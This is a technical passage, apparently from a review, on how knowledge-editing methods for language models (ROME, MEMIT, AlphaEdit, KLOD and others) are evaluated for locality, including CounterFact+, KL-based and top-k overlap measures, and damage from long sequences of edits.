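A model edited with KE scores slightly better than an unedited one on zsRE, but it fails more than two thirds of the neighborhood prompts on CounterFact. The choice of locality questions explains only part of this difference, because CounterFact's false objects probably need larger changes to the weights than zsRE's more plausible answers.

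ROME lowered the neighborhood score by 2.7 points, from 78.1 to 75.4. With ten prompts per edit, this is about one extra failure for every four edits. In a test of 2,000 records on GPT-J, ROME lowered the score from 83.0 to 78.9, which is about two extra failures for every five edits. These are net figures, since an edit can also turn a failure into a pass.

The magnitudes look a little worse for ROME. On GPT-J, the average margin of the old object over the new one fell by more than a quarter, from 7.3 points to 5.2. The average doesn't show whether ROME slightly reduced many margins or reversed a few large ones.

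Two other editing methods came close to ROME's neighborhood scores. Knowledge Neurons, which changes a few selected neurons, had a neighborhood score of 72.9 on GPT-2 XL, but its efficacy was only 28.7, so it had barely edited anything. On GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning had a neighborhood score of 78.6 and ROME had 78.9, but ROME scored 99.1 on generalization and constrained fine-tuning scored only 47.9.

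In 2022, it was an open question whether anyone could change a fact robustly without making the model give the new answer for similar subjects. Of the editors that Meng and colleagues tested, only ROME did both well. The result also supports their account of the mechanism. If the key is specific to the subject, an edit about Gazi University should leave the model's answers about the Turkish Red Crescent mostly unchanged, even when the sentence is otherwise identical.

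Meng and colleagues also asked fifteen volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The researchers took this to mean that ROME somewhat reduces fluency in a way their other metrics don't capture.

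### Agreement with the unedited model

The other common form of the locality score, agreement with the unedited model, needs no answer key, so the model's old mistakes don't count against an edit. Agreement also catches some changes that the neighborhood score misses. If the model said "Ankara" for AnadoluJet before the edit and says "Istanbul" afterwards, the new answer fails on agreement but can still pass on the neighborhood score. However, agreement usually compares only the model's final answers, so if the probability of "Ankara" falls from 90% to 40% and no other city overtakes it, the score doesn't change.

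Agreement scores can also be much lower than those in ROME's original results. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* edited 1,000 records each from CounterFact and zsRE, one after another. With AlphaEdit, agreement on CounterFact was 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for GPT-J. On zsRE, it was 0.38 and 0.32, respectively. The random questions in zsRE can therefore detect change, at least over long runs of edits, but scoring them by accuracy hides some of it.

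Neither reference is obviously the right one, because the answer key and the unedited model often disagree.

### The same tests in 2026

The datasets and criteria are still standard. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used zsRE, CounterFact and the newer WikiFactDiff, and took the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality, as Meng and colleagues had done. Wang and colleagues used only zsRE and CounterFact and took their metrics from earlier work, including two papers published in 2025.

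*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls both datasets standard benchmarks and calls success rate, generality and locality standard metrics, but its locality scores are very different from ROME's. On CounterFact with Llama 3, GRACE and SERAC, two editors that don't change the model's weights, both score 21.6. The paper defines locality as whether the model's most probable answer is still the original one. If "original" meant the unedited model's own answer, these editors should score close to 100. The scores are probably low because "original" means the answer in the dataset, which the unedited model seldom ranks first.

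Wang and colleagues' figures support this. They scored unedited Llama 3 8B on CounterFact by the usual comparison of two objects, and again by whether the correct answer came first. With agreement added, three pass rules give the same untouched model very different locality scores:

| A prompt counts as a pass if … | Unedited Llama 3 8B on CounterFact |
| --- | --- |
| the old object is more probable than the new one | 89.77 |
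| the old object is the most probable answer | 21.74 |
| the answer is the same as before editing | 100 (by definition) |

A locality of 20 can therefore be excellent or terrible, and a reader needs the unedited model's score to know which.

The pass rule can also change which editor looks better. After 8,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 48.54 on the usual comparison, and Wang and colleagues' own method scored 45.70. When the old object had to be the most probable answer, AlphaEdit scored 1.49 and their method scored 10.80. ROME fell from 48.52 to 1.17.

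I expect a badly damaged model to score near 50. If its probabilities no longer depend on the question, it will still rate the correct object above the incorrect one about half the time. A score of 48.5 on the usual comparison can therefore suggest that a model kept half its knowledge when it may have kept almost none.

### What the neighborhood test never asks

None of the ten neighborhood prompts in record 1067 names Gazi University, so the neighborhood score stays the same even if the edited model produces text giving the university a Scottish founder. This gap is serious because a ROME edit changes the layer's output most when a prompt names the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues later built CounterFact+, which adds the edited subject to the prompts.

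CounterFact does have prompts that make the model write freely about the edited subject, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". But the consistency score for the resulting text measures how closely its vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new object, in this case organizations in Glasgow. A false detail about the university can therefore raise the score if it uses words common in those articles.

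Such details appear in one of Meng and colleagues' samples. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would say Garth Knox was born in Frankfurt. The model then wrote that he had studied philosophy at the University of Frankfurt and taken a doctorate at Tübingen. The edit contained neither claim, but Meng and colleagues describe the passage as correct, presumably because it gives the requested birthplace. Elsewhere they warn that even a successfully edited model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false.

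The neighborhood test also compares the probabilities of only two answers. An edit that makes "Glasgow" more probable may well do the same for "Edinburgh" and "Scotland", since the model probably represents them similarly. If the model then says the Turkish Red Crescent is in Edinburgh, the model still passes as long as "Ankara" is more probable than "Glasgow".

The test also doesn't cover what should follow from the edit. If Gazi University had its headquarters in Glasgow, it would presumably be in the United Kingdom, but no neighborhood prompt tests which country the edited model places it in. Meng and colleagues did find encouraging signs in their samples. After they used ROME to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in both models, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, and GPT-J placed Edinburgh's castle there. A later benchmark, RippleEdits, tests such consequences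 systematically.

Finally, a good neighborhood score is no evidence that the model treats the new fact as true, and high efficacy is only weak evidence. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning attention weights in a late layer. Both edited models completed the sentence about the tower's location with "Rome". When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the ROME-edited model described it as the symbol of Rome, while the fine-tuned model described it as a symbol of France and then generated text about Paris.

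## Tests that name the edited subject

When a prompt names the edited subject, an edited model may answer an unrelated question with the new object. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this the problem of "loud facts". In their example, an edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then led the model to say Obama was born in Rome, and it raised the model's scores for related words such as "Vatican". The edit also raised the model's highest logit (the raw score behind a word's probability), which suggests that it did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome" where appropriate.

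### CounterFact+

To measure the problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. The original test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ changes it to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". With either prompt, the model passes if it rates "French" above "English".

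They tested single edits to three models. These are the neighborhood scores for GPT-J, as percentages:

| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | 20 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 | 5 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 | 22 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 | 26 |

Of the three editors, MEMIT scores highest on the old test and constrained fine-tuning scores highest on the new one. MEMIT scores higher than ROME on both. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scores 76 on the old test, compared with 71 for constrained fine-tuning, but 14 on the new test, compared with 38.

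This doesn't make constrained fine-tuning the better editor. It generalized poorly in Meng and colleagues' tests, and an edit that barely works outside its own prompt is less likely to change the answers to other prompts.

### How much of the drop the edit causes

The unedited model also loses 20 points. The added sentence puts "English" just before the question, and language models tend to repeat recent words. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest this recency bias as a likely cause. Only the drop beyond those 20 points can be attributed to the edit. For ROME, that is 26 of the 46 points it loses.

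The subtraction is rough because it assumes the two effects add up. The added sentence may leave "French" only slightly ahead of "English", so even a small effect from the edit would reverse the order. But constrained fine-tuning was tested on the same prompts and lost only 5 extra points.

The average margins are better evidence against the edits. In unedited GPT-J, the added sentence widened the correct answer's average lead over the new object from 7 percentage points to 11, even though the model failed more prompts. After ROME edits, the same sentence turned a 5-point lead into a 12-point deficit.

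The edit might also have changed how the model uses context in general. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that successive edits can change how a model weighs a document against its own memory, even on unedited facts. CounterFact+ can't separate this from the effect of naming the subject, because the added sentence both names the subject and supplies a claim the model can rely on.

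### Neighborhood KL Divergence

The neighborhood score compares two answers, so it misses a rise in "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Neighborhood KL Divergence (NKL), which uses the probability of every possible next token:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w)).

P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives token w, P*(w) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. NKL is zero if the edit changed nothing. The following made-up figures for "Notre-Dame is in the city of" show what it adds:

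| | Paris | Rome | Lyon | Vatican | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 40% | 1% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| After the edit | 40% | 1% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

The model passes the neighborhood test both times, and the margin between "Paris" and "Rome" stays at 39 points. But "Lyon" and "Vatican" have swapped probabilities, which gives an NKL of 0.30 × ln 30 − 0.01 × ln 30, or about 0.99.

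Both models get the same prompt, so recency bias doesn't affect NKL the way it affects the neighborhood score. On ordinary CounterFact prompts, ROME and constrained fine-tuning moved GPT-J about equally far from its original predictions, and MEMIT moved it less than a third as far. On CounterFact+, MEMIT's divergence was almost twice that of constrained fine-tuning, and ROME's was about 3.5 times as large.

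Only these ratios are informative. The largest published value, 0.000033, seems too small given how many answers changed. The program may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing.

### Other questions about the same subject

A prompt can name the subject without mentioning the new object, so the model can't simply repeat that object from the prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the test prompts the model with "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model passes if it ranks the true color above "New York".

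They used 1,683 facts, drawn equally from CounterFact and a dataset about popular Wikipedia subjects. GPT-4 screened out questions whose answers the edit might properly change. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen, for example, his birthplace might reasonably change too, but his gender should not. Wang and colleagues also ran the ordinary neighborhood test and a version with the edited statement in front, as in CounterFact+:

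| Model | Neighborhood | Edited statement in front | Other relations of the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

When the edited statement comes before the prompt, the GPT-J scores are close to those from CounterFact+. The scores for other relations are much worse relative to the unedited model, and recency bias can't explain them. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on questions about other relations, and the correct answer had 3.3%. Llama 3 does no better overall, but in that model MEMIT does more damage than ROME.

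EVOKE, an earlier benchmark introduced in Zhang, Ye and colleagues' *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), produced similar results. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and a test then asks when Microsoft was founded. Unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new object (Steve Jobs in the example) on 80.4% of such questions. This fell to 17.7% after MEMIT edits and 6.8% after ROME edits. It was still 77.1% after constrained fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the method's weak results on reworded questions make this less meaningful.

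An edited model can even give the new object when it is the wrong kind of answer. *REACT* (2025) describes an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Doncic to the Lakers, after which a model might answer "Lakers" when asked who he plays with. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROME, applied to Llama 2 7B, scored 29.9 on RippleEdits questions about other relations of the edited subject, compared with 93.5 for ordinary specificity on CounterFact.

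AlphaEdit, the newer editor that avoids heavily used directions, has the same weakness. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINE-KED, a benchmark of facts that share the edited subject. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit lowered the ordinary neighborhood score only from 81.0 to 79.3, but the FINE-KED score from 87.6 to 57.2. On Llama 3 8B, the FINE-KED score fell from 80.9 to 65.6. These drops are smaller than those Wang and colleagues found, but the benchmarks use different questions. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on Llama 3 and worse on GPT-J, so its projection does not consistently protect other facts about the subject.

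The damage is less clear when the question supplies the possible answers. Wang and colleagues put edited statements in front of questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question. GPT-J scored 74.1 before editing and 74.4 after edits with ROME. One likely reason the score didn't drop is that the new object was not among the choices. But the larger GPT-NeoX's score fell from 76.5 to 64.7 after edits with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, so fixed choices don't always prevent the problem.

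### Attention drift

Attention in each layer consists of several heads. Each head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from the current token and each earlier one. Wang and colleagues propose that an edit causes "attention drift", in which some heads in the middle and upper layers attend too strongly to the edited subject. These heads then bring "New York" to the end of the prompt, whatever the question is.

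They first tested this by copying parts of an edited GPT-J's computation into the unedited model. With the edited statement in front of the prompt, the whole edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying the MLP outputs from six adjacent layers lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as expected, since ROME edits an MLP. But copying attention outputs also lowered it, by up to 3.74 points, even though ROME doesn't change any attention parameters. Attention must therefore be responding to the hidden states that the edit altered.

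Wang and colleagues then measured how much each attention head's weights over earlier tokens changed. The correlation between the total change and the probability of the new object was 0.49 when the edited statement came first, and 0.62 on other relations of the subject. The size of the change in the hidden state predicted this probability less well, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31.

The stronger evidence that attention causes the errors comes from an intervention, because a correlation could arise without causation. Wang and colleagues restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten adjacent layers of the edited model. This cut the new object's probability by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other.

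The drift probably starts in ROME's search for the value v*. The search rewards any vector that makes the model say "New York", even if that vector attracts attention regardless of the question. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated 100 ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, but prevented the search from improving its result through the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%. For these facts, the score with the edited statement in front was 40.3, compared with 16.0 for ordinary ROME and 56.0 for the unedited model. For the remaining facts, efficacy fell from 98.4 to 71.4. ROME seems to depend on extra attention for only some facts.

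This account explains why edits spill over but not why they suppress the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) makes this criticism and studies the question using a mask that reverses edits.

### How much the remedies recover

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for v*:

new loss(z) = loss(z) + γ × Σ KL(attention before ‖ attention after).

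The sum covers only heads that attend to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. Restraining every head worked less well, so some changes in attention seem harmless or useful.

With ROME on GPT-J, SADR raised the score on prompts preceded by the edited statement from 30.4 to 49.4, recovering about 60% of the loss from the edit. It raised the score on other relations of the subject from 11.9 to 27.8, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. On Llama 3, it recovered about half and a little under a third, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about its subject, which restraining attention would not restore.

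SADR weakens the edit more than the usual pass rates suggest. On Llama 3, ROME's pass rate for generalization fell only from 99.5 to 96.9 with SADR, but the average probability of the new object on reworded prompts fell from 64.1% to 47.0%.

SADR also helped two editors that work differently, though neither became reliable. On other relations of the edited subject, WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, scored 25.2 without SADR and 36.4 with it, while MEND rose from 24.5 to 39.7.

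Zhang and colleagues, who built EVOKE, had about as much success with a different remedy. They trained the edited model to process the new fact much as an unedited model would if the fact were in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this raised the score on other questions about the subject from 6.8 to 28.4. When the edited statement came before the question, the score rose from 32.6 to 49.7.

The developers of FINE-KED tried to separate the facts before editing. Their editor, DiKE, uses a trained network to split the subject's hidden state into a part related to the edited fact and a part holding other facts. It then changes MEMIT's update Δ to

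(BᵀB + I)⁻¹Δ,

where B is the matrix that the network uses to extract the part holding other facts, and I is the identity matrix. This shrinks the update in directions that B uses strongly and leaves it unchanged in directions that B ignores. On FINE-KED, DiKE scored 71.3 on GPT-J and 70.6 on Llama 3, while MEMIT scored 59.7 and 61.5. It therefore avoided a little under half of MEMIT's damage.

A simpler approach is to list other facts about the subject and tell the editor to preserve them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, this raised MEMIT's FINE-KED score from 61.5 to 66.3, but it requires writing extra constraints for every edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) generates these lists with prompts. For an edit to the president of the USA, the list contains the country's capital, currency, language and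 continent.

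## Scoring against answer keys or against the unedited model

A locality score compares the edited model with some standard, usually an answer key such as "Ankara" for the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the standard should be the model's own behavior before the edit. For any question q that the edit was not meant to affect, they measure

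deviation(q) = d(output before the edit, output after the edit),

where d is some measure of difference.

### What an answer key assumes

Liu and colleagues had an unedited model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, answer 2,000 locality questions from zsRE. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer agreed with the key. Only about 33% did. On CounterFact, 51% did. An edit can't destroy knowledge that the model never had, so if the unedited model already disagreed with the key on a question, a wrong answer after the edit is no evidence of damage.

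A right answer can also fail because of its wording. If the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that answers "MIT" gets no credit under exact matching. Among the answers the judge had accepted, only 0.5% matched the key exactly on zsRE, compared with 35.7% on CounterFact. The rate is probably higher on CounterFact because its prompts are unfinished sentences, which a model tends to complete with the object itself. A chat model may instead begin its reply to a zsRE question with "The" or by repeating part of the question.

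The usual score for zsRE is more lenient, but it can give a model credit for parts of an answer it would not have produced. The program gives the model the question followed by the key's answer, and measures the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. This is called teacher forcing, because the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, even if it would have generated different ones. Suppose each word of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" is one token. A model with no information about where someone works will miss "Massachusetts", but given that word, it will probably predict the other three and score 75%.

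Liu and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3 scored 40.6% on the zsRE questions that the judge marked it as answering correctly and 37.6% on the others. The score therefore hardly depends on whether the model's answer is correct.

The two-answer comparison on CounterFact, which checks only whether the old object is more probable than the new one, is more reliable. Unedited Llama 3 passed 97.6% of the prompts it had answered correctly and 81.2% of the others. Liu and colleagues argue that fluent wording can distort this score too, but the 81.2% could also reflect partial knowledge. A model that places a Turkish organization in Istanbul instead of Ankara may still have enough information to rate "Ankara" as more probable than "Glasgow".

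### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues recommend two measures that need no answer key. One is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit, which is also the basis of Neighborhood KL Divergence. They don't claim this measure is new and use it mainly as a baseline, but a value such as 0.43 means little to most readers.

The other measure, top-k overlap, is a percentage. The program lists the k tokens that each model considers most probable right after the question, and computes

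overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k.

Here is a made-up example for the prompt "Notre-Dame is in the city of", with k = 5:

| | Five most probable tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Before the edit | Paris, Lyon, Reims, Rouen, Nice |
| After the edit | Paris, Rome, Lyon, Milan, Reims |

The lists share three tokens, so the top-5 overlap is 60%. The top-1 overlap is 100%, because "Paris" comes first on both lists, and the model also passes the two-answer comparison. A larger k makes the test stricter here, but overlap doesn't measure order or probability within the lists.

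### The same edits at five strengths

To compare the scores, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in a single batch, once for each of five values of λ. λ is the weight that MEMIT's formula puts on preserving the outputs for old keys. The usual value is 15,000, and lower values let the edits change those outputs more. As λ fell from the highest value to the lowest, the average change grew about 2,900-fold in the first edited layer.

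| λ | Two-answer comparison | Exact answer | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 21.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 23.8 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 23.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 0.552 |

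Even at the usual setting, the most probable token changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts. The two-answer comparison varies by only 2.6 points across the five settings, so a reader who saw only that column would wrongly conclude that MEMIT barely affects neighboring facts at any setting.

The exact-answer score moves in the wrong direction, since it is higher for every edited model than for the unedited one. On zsRE, the edits at λ = 15,000 also raised the exact-answer score from 0.2 to 5.2 and the teacher-forcing score from 38.5 to 43.4. The edits appeared to improve the model's knowledge of unrelated facts when judged by the answer key, but they changed its most probable first token on 56% of the questions.

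Liu and colleagues also say that the older scores correlate only weakly with the strength of MEMIT's protection. That is true of the exact-answer score on CounterFact, which had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.20, but not of the two-answer comparison, which reached 0.87. The two-answer comparison ordered 14 of the 15 possible pairs of rows correctly, so its weakness on Llama 3 is that its scores differ very little between rows.

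In the same experiment, the two-answer score fell more on other models, from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL. Top-1 overlap still fell much further on both, but the drops in the two-answer score were large enough to reveal a problem.

### Ten editors on two scales

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on the same task. These are four of them on CounterFact with Llama 3 8B:

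| Editor | Efficacy | Two-answer comparison | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 0.63 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 0.09 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 5.62 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT look equally safe on the two-answer comparison. But KL divergence shows that AlphaEdit changed the model's predictions more, even though its projection is supposed to protect old keys. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the projection being only approximate. On Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 XL, MEMIT also scores better on the two-answer comparison, by 6.6 and 4.7 points.

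Fang and colleagues had found the opposite, that AlphaEdit preserved more than MEMIT. But they made their 2,000 edits in sequence, and in that setting AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. This protection has no effect when all the edits are made in one batch, because there are no earlier edits to protect.

RLEdit, for example, which uses a separate network to predict the weight changes, damaged the model so badly that the most probable token stayed the same as before editing on fewer than 3% of the prompts. The damaged model scored near 50 on the two-answer comparison.

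WISE is harder to interpret. It changed the model's predictions less than MEMIT did, yet it has a lower two-answer score. Its high overlap is also unimpressive, because most of its edits failed (efficacy 18.0).

To further support their measures, Liu and colleagues checked whether editors rank the same way on CounterFact and zsRE, reasoning that an editor's quality shouldn't depend much on the dataset. On Llama 3, the rank correlation between the datasets was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.28 for exact answers. It was −0.09 for the remaining answer-key score, but this figure is unfair because it appears to correlate two different measures, the two-answer comparison on CounterFact and the teacher-forcing score on zsRE, where the two-answer comparison wasn't available. On GPT-2 XL, the correlation for top-1 overlap was only 0.47.

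The choice of k can change which editor scores higher. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on top-1 overlap (73.0 to 70.6) but lost on top-5 overlap (45.0 to 47.1).

### Change is not the same as falsehood

Both new measures use only the model's prediction for the first token of the answer. If a model starts its answer with "The" both before and after an edit but names a different city after it, top-1 overlap counts the answer as unchanged. If the model switches from "The headquarters are in Ankara" to "Ankara", top-1 overlap counts a change even though the fact is the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss changes later in the answer.

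This matters more on zsRE than on CounterFact. *KLOD* sampled 3,000 edits from each dataset and found that, for Llama 3, 77.1% of the new objects in zsRE have more than one token, compared with 1.3% in CounterFact. The first token is therefore usually enough to determine the answer on CounterFact, but often not on zsRE.

The λ experiment is also weaker support for the new measures than it looks. MEMIT's penalty limits how much the edited layers' outputs change for old keys, so a score that measures change in the model's output should track that penalty almost by construction. The experiment shows that KL divergence and overlap detect change, but it can't show that the change did any harm. Liu and colleagues concede that the penalty's strength doesn't uniquely determine locality.

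A high λ also weakens the edits. The results include no efficacy scores for the different values of λ, so some of the high overlap at λ = 1,500,000 may come from edits that had little effect.

The table of five strengths contains evidence that many changes were harmless. At λ = 150, about 26% of the most probable tokens changed, but the share of exactly correct answers rose from 21.3% to 23.0%, so some of the changes must have replaced a wrong or differently worded answer with the one in the key. The model may have picked up the answer format from the edits, which may also explain the rise in zsRE accuracy in *HiEdit*.

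Counting collateral falsehoods requires both an answer key and the unedited model. A tester would start with questions the unedited model answers correctly, as Liu and colleagues did when they sorted the test questions, and then have a judge decide whether the edited model's answers are still true, whatever their wording. Answer-key scores count errors against the edit even if the model made them before it. Agreement scores ignore those old errors but treat harmless rewording as damage.

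### General exams barely register an edit

Some researchers check for side effects with a general exam such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. *Everything is Editable* used MMLU questions as its locality test, and none of its editing methods changed the model's accuracy by more than about 1.2 points. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) suspected that the exam was not sensitive enough.

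They edited Llama 3 8B with 975 passages, one at a time, and built three locality tests for each. One used a Wikipedia passage on a related topic that didn't share the edited facts, another used a random Wikipedia passage, and the third was a short factual question. They compared the model's output before and after each edit for similarity in meaning and overlap in wording.

| Editor | MMLU accuracy | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in wording |
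| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 63.3 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| MEMIT | 64.0 | 82.0 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| AnyEdit | 62.9 | 79.2 | 43.3 |

AnyEdit, an editor designed for long texts, had the largest drop on MMLU, at only 1.2 points. On the purpose-built tests, every editor lost at least 16 points of similarity in meaning.

The columns use different scales, so a loss of 20 points in similarity doesn't mean that 20% of the answers became false. Similarity scores also don't fall to zero in practice. The unedited model's answers to the edited questions scored 64 against the texts that the edits were meant to install, which were supposed to be new to it. A score of 80 therefore reflects a bigger change than it would on a scale that reached zero. But a paraphrase loses points too, especially for wording.

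The comparison shows that an unchanged MMLU score is poor evidence of locality. Few exam questions relate to a given edit, and the new content is seldom among the answer choices.

### What replaces the old answers

The two-answer comparison works best if an edit does damage by making the new object a more likely answer to other questions. *KLOD* tested how often this happens. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it took every locality prompt where the model's most probable token had changed and checked whether the new token belonged to the new object of the matching edit.

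| Dataset and training | Predictions changed | To the new object | To something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact, without KLOD's protection | 98.0% | 19.0% | 79.0% |
| CounterFact, full KLOD | 55.3% | 12.0% | 43.2% |
| zsRE, without KLOD's protection | 49.1% | 0.09% | 49.0% |
| zsRE, full KLOD | 13.5% | 0.05% | 13.5% |

On CounterFact, only about one in five changed predictions went to the new object, and on zsRE almost none did. The difference makes sense because a CounterFact neighborhood prompt shares the edit's relation. If an edit moves an organization's headquarters to Glasgow, "Glasgow" is still a plausible answer to a prompt about another organization's headquarters, but not to a zsRE prompt about the year a strike ended.

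The breakdown probably understates how far inserted answers spread. It compares each prompt only with its own edit, so if the edit about Gazi University causes the model to output "Glasgow" on a prompt for another edit, the answer counts as "something else". This could be common, since the edits insert 3,000 new objects. The analysis covers only editors based on fine-tuning, so the proportions may differ for ROME or MEMIT.

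KLOD's own method offers a clue about the rest of the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards anything that makes "Glasgow" more probable, including arbitrary changes to the probabilities of all the other tokens. KLOD stops pushing once "Glasgow" reaches 85%, and it adds a penalty for changing the other tokens relative to one another. To compute this penalty, it leaves out the new object o* and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

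q(w) = P(w) / (1 − P(o*)).

The penalty is the KL divergence between q before and after the edit. Without the penalty, locality on CounterFact fell from 44.75 to 9.15, while efficacy stayed at 99.70.

The penalty applies only to the prompts being edited, but it also preserved the model's answers to other prompts. This suggests that much of the damage comes from general disturbance to the model's predictions. A test that checks only for the new object is likely to miss this disturbance.

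### After thousands of edits

The damage from a single edit may be small, but it accumulates. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) edited Llama 2 7B and other models one fact at a time and tested them on general benchmarks for knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. Most editing methods preserved these abilities for fewer than 20 edits, although PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

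Newer editors can make more edits before the model degrades, but general ability and locality can still diverge. *KLOD* reports both for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. It measures locality as agreement with the unedited model, and general ability as the average score on five benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of math problems.

| Editor | Efficacy | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
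| None | 0.9 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

UltraEdit, which computes its weight changes with simple linear algebra, kept nearly all of the model's general ability, but agreement on neighborhood prompts fell to 6.4. Someone who checked only the general-ability benchmarks would have judged it harmless. It lost as little general ability as KLOD did, but its locality score was a seventh of KLOD's.

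The comparison isn't quite even, because ROME made its edits one after another, whereas KLOD and LocFT-BF, another fine-tuning method, trained on all 3,000 edits together over 25 passes. KLOD also tested much longer runs on zsRE. After 150,000 edits, its locality was still around 60, compared with about 30 for LocFT-BF and 10 for UltraEdit.

Collapse can also be sudden. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 88.05 and a locality of 20.10 after 1,000 CounterFact edits. After 3,000 edits, efficacy was 0 and locality was 0.07.

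*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) explains why long sequences do so much more damage than a single large batch. An editor such as MEMIT, run repeatedly, computes each change without regard to earlier edits. If each change can have up to some fixed size, then t edits can add up to t times that size. An editor that protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, faces a stronger restraint each time. The largest possible change at step t shrinks roughly like 1/t, and

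1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≤ 1 + log t,

so the total can grow only logarithmically. If the editor instead recomputes the best solution for all edits so far, the total stays below a fixed limit.

An editor can do this without storing every edit. It keeps two running sums,

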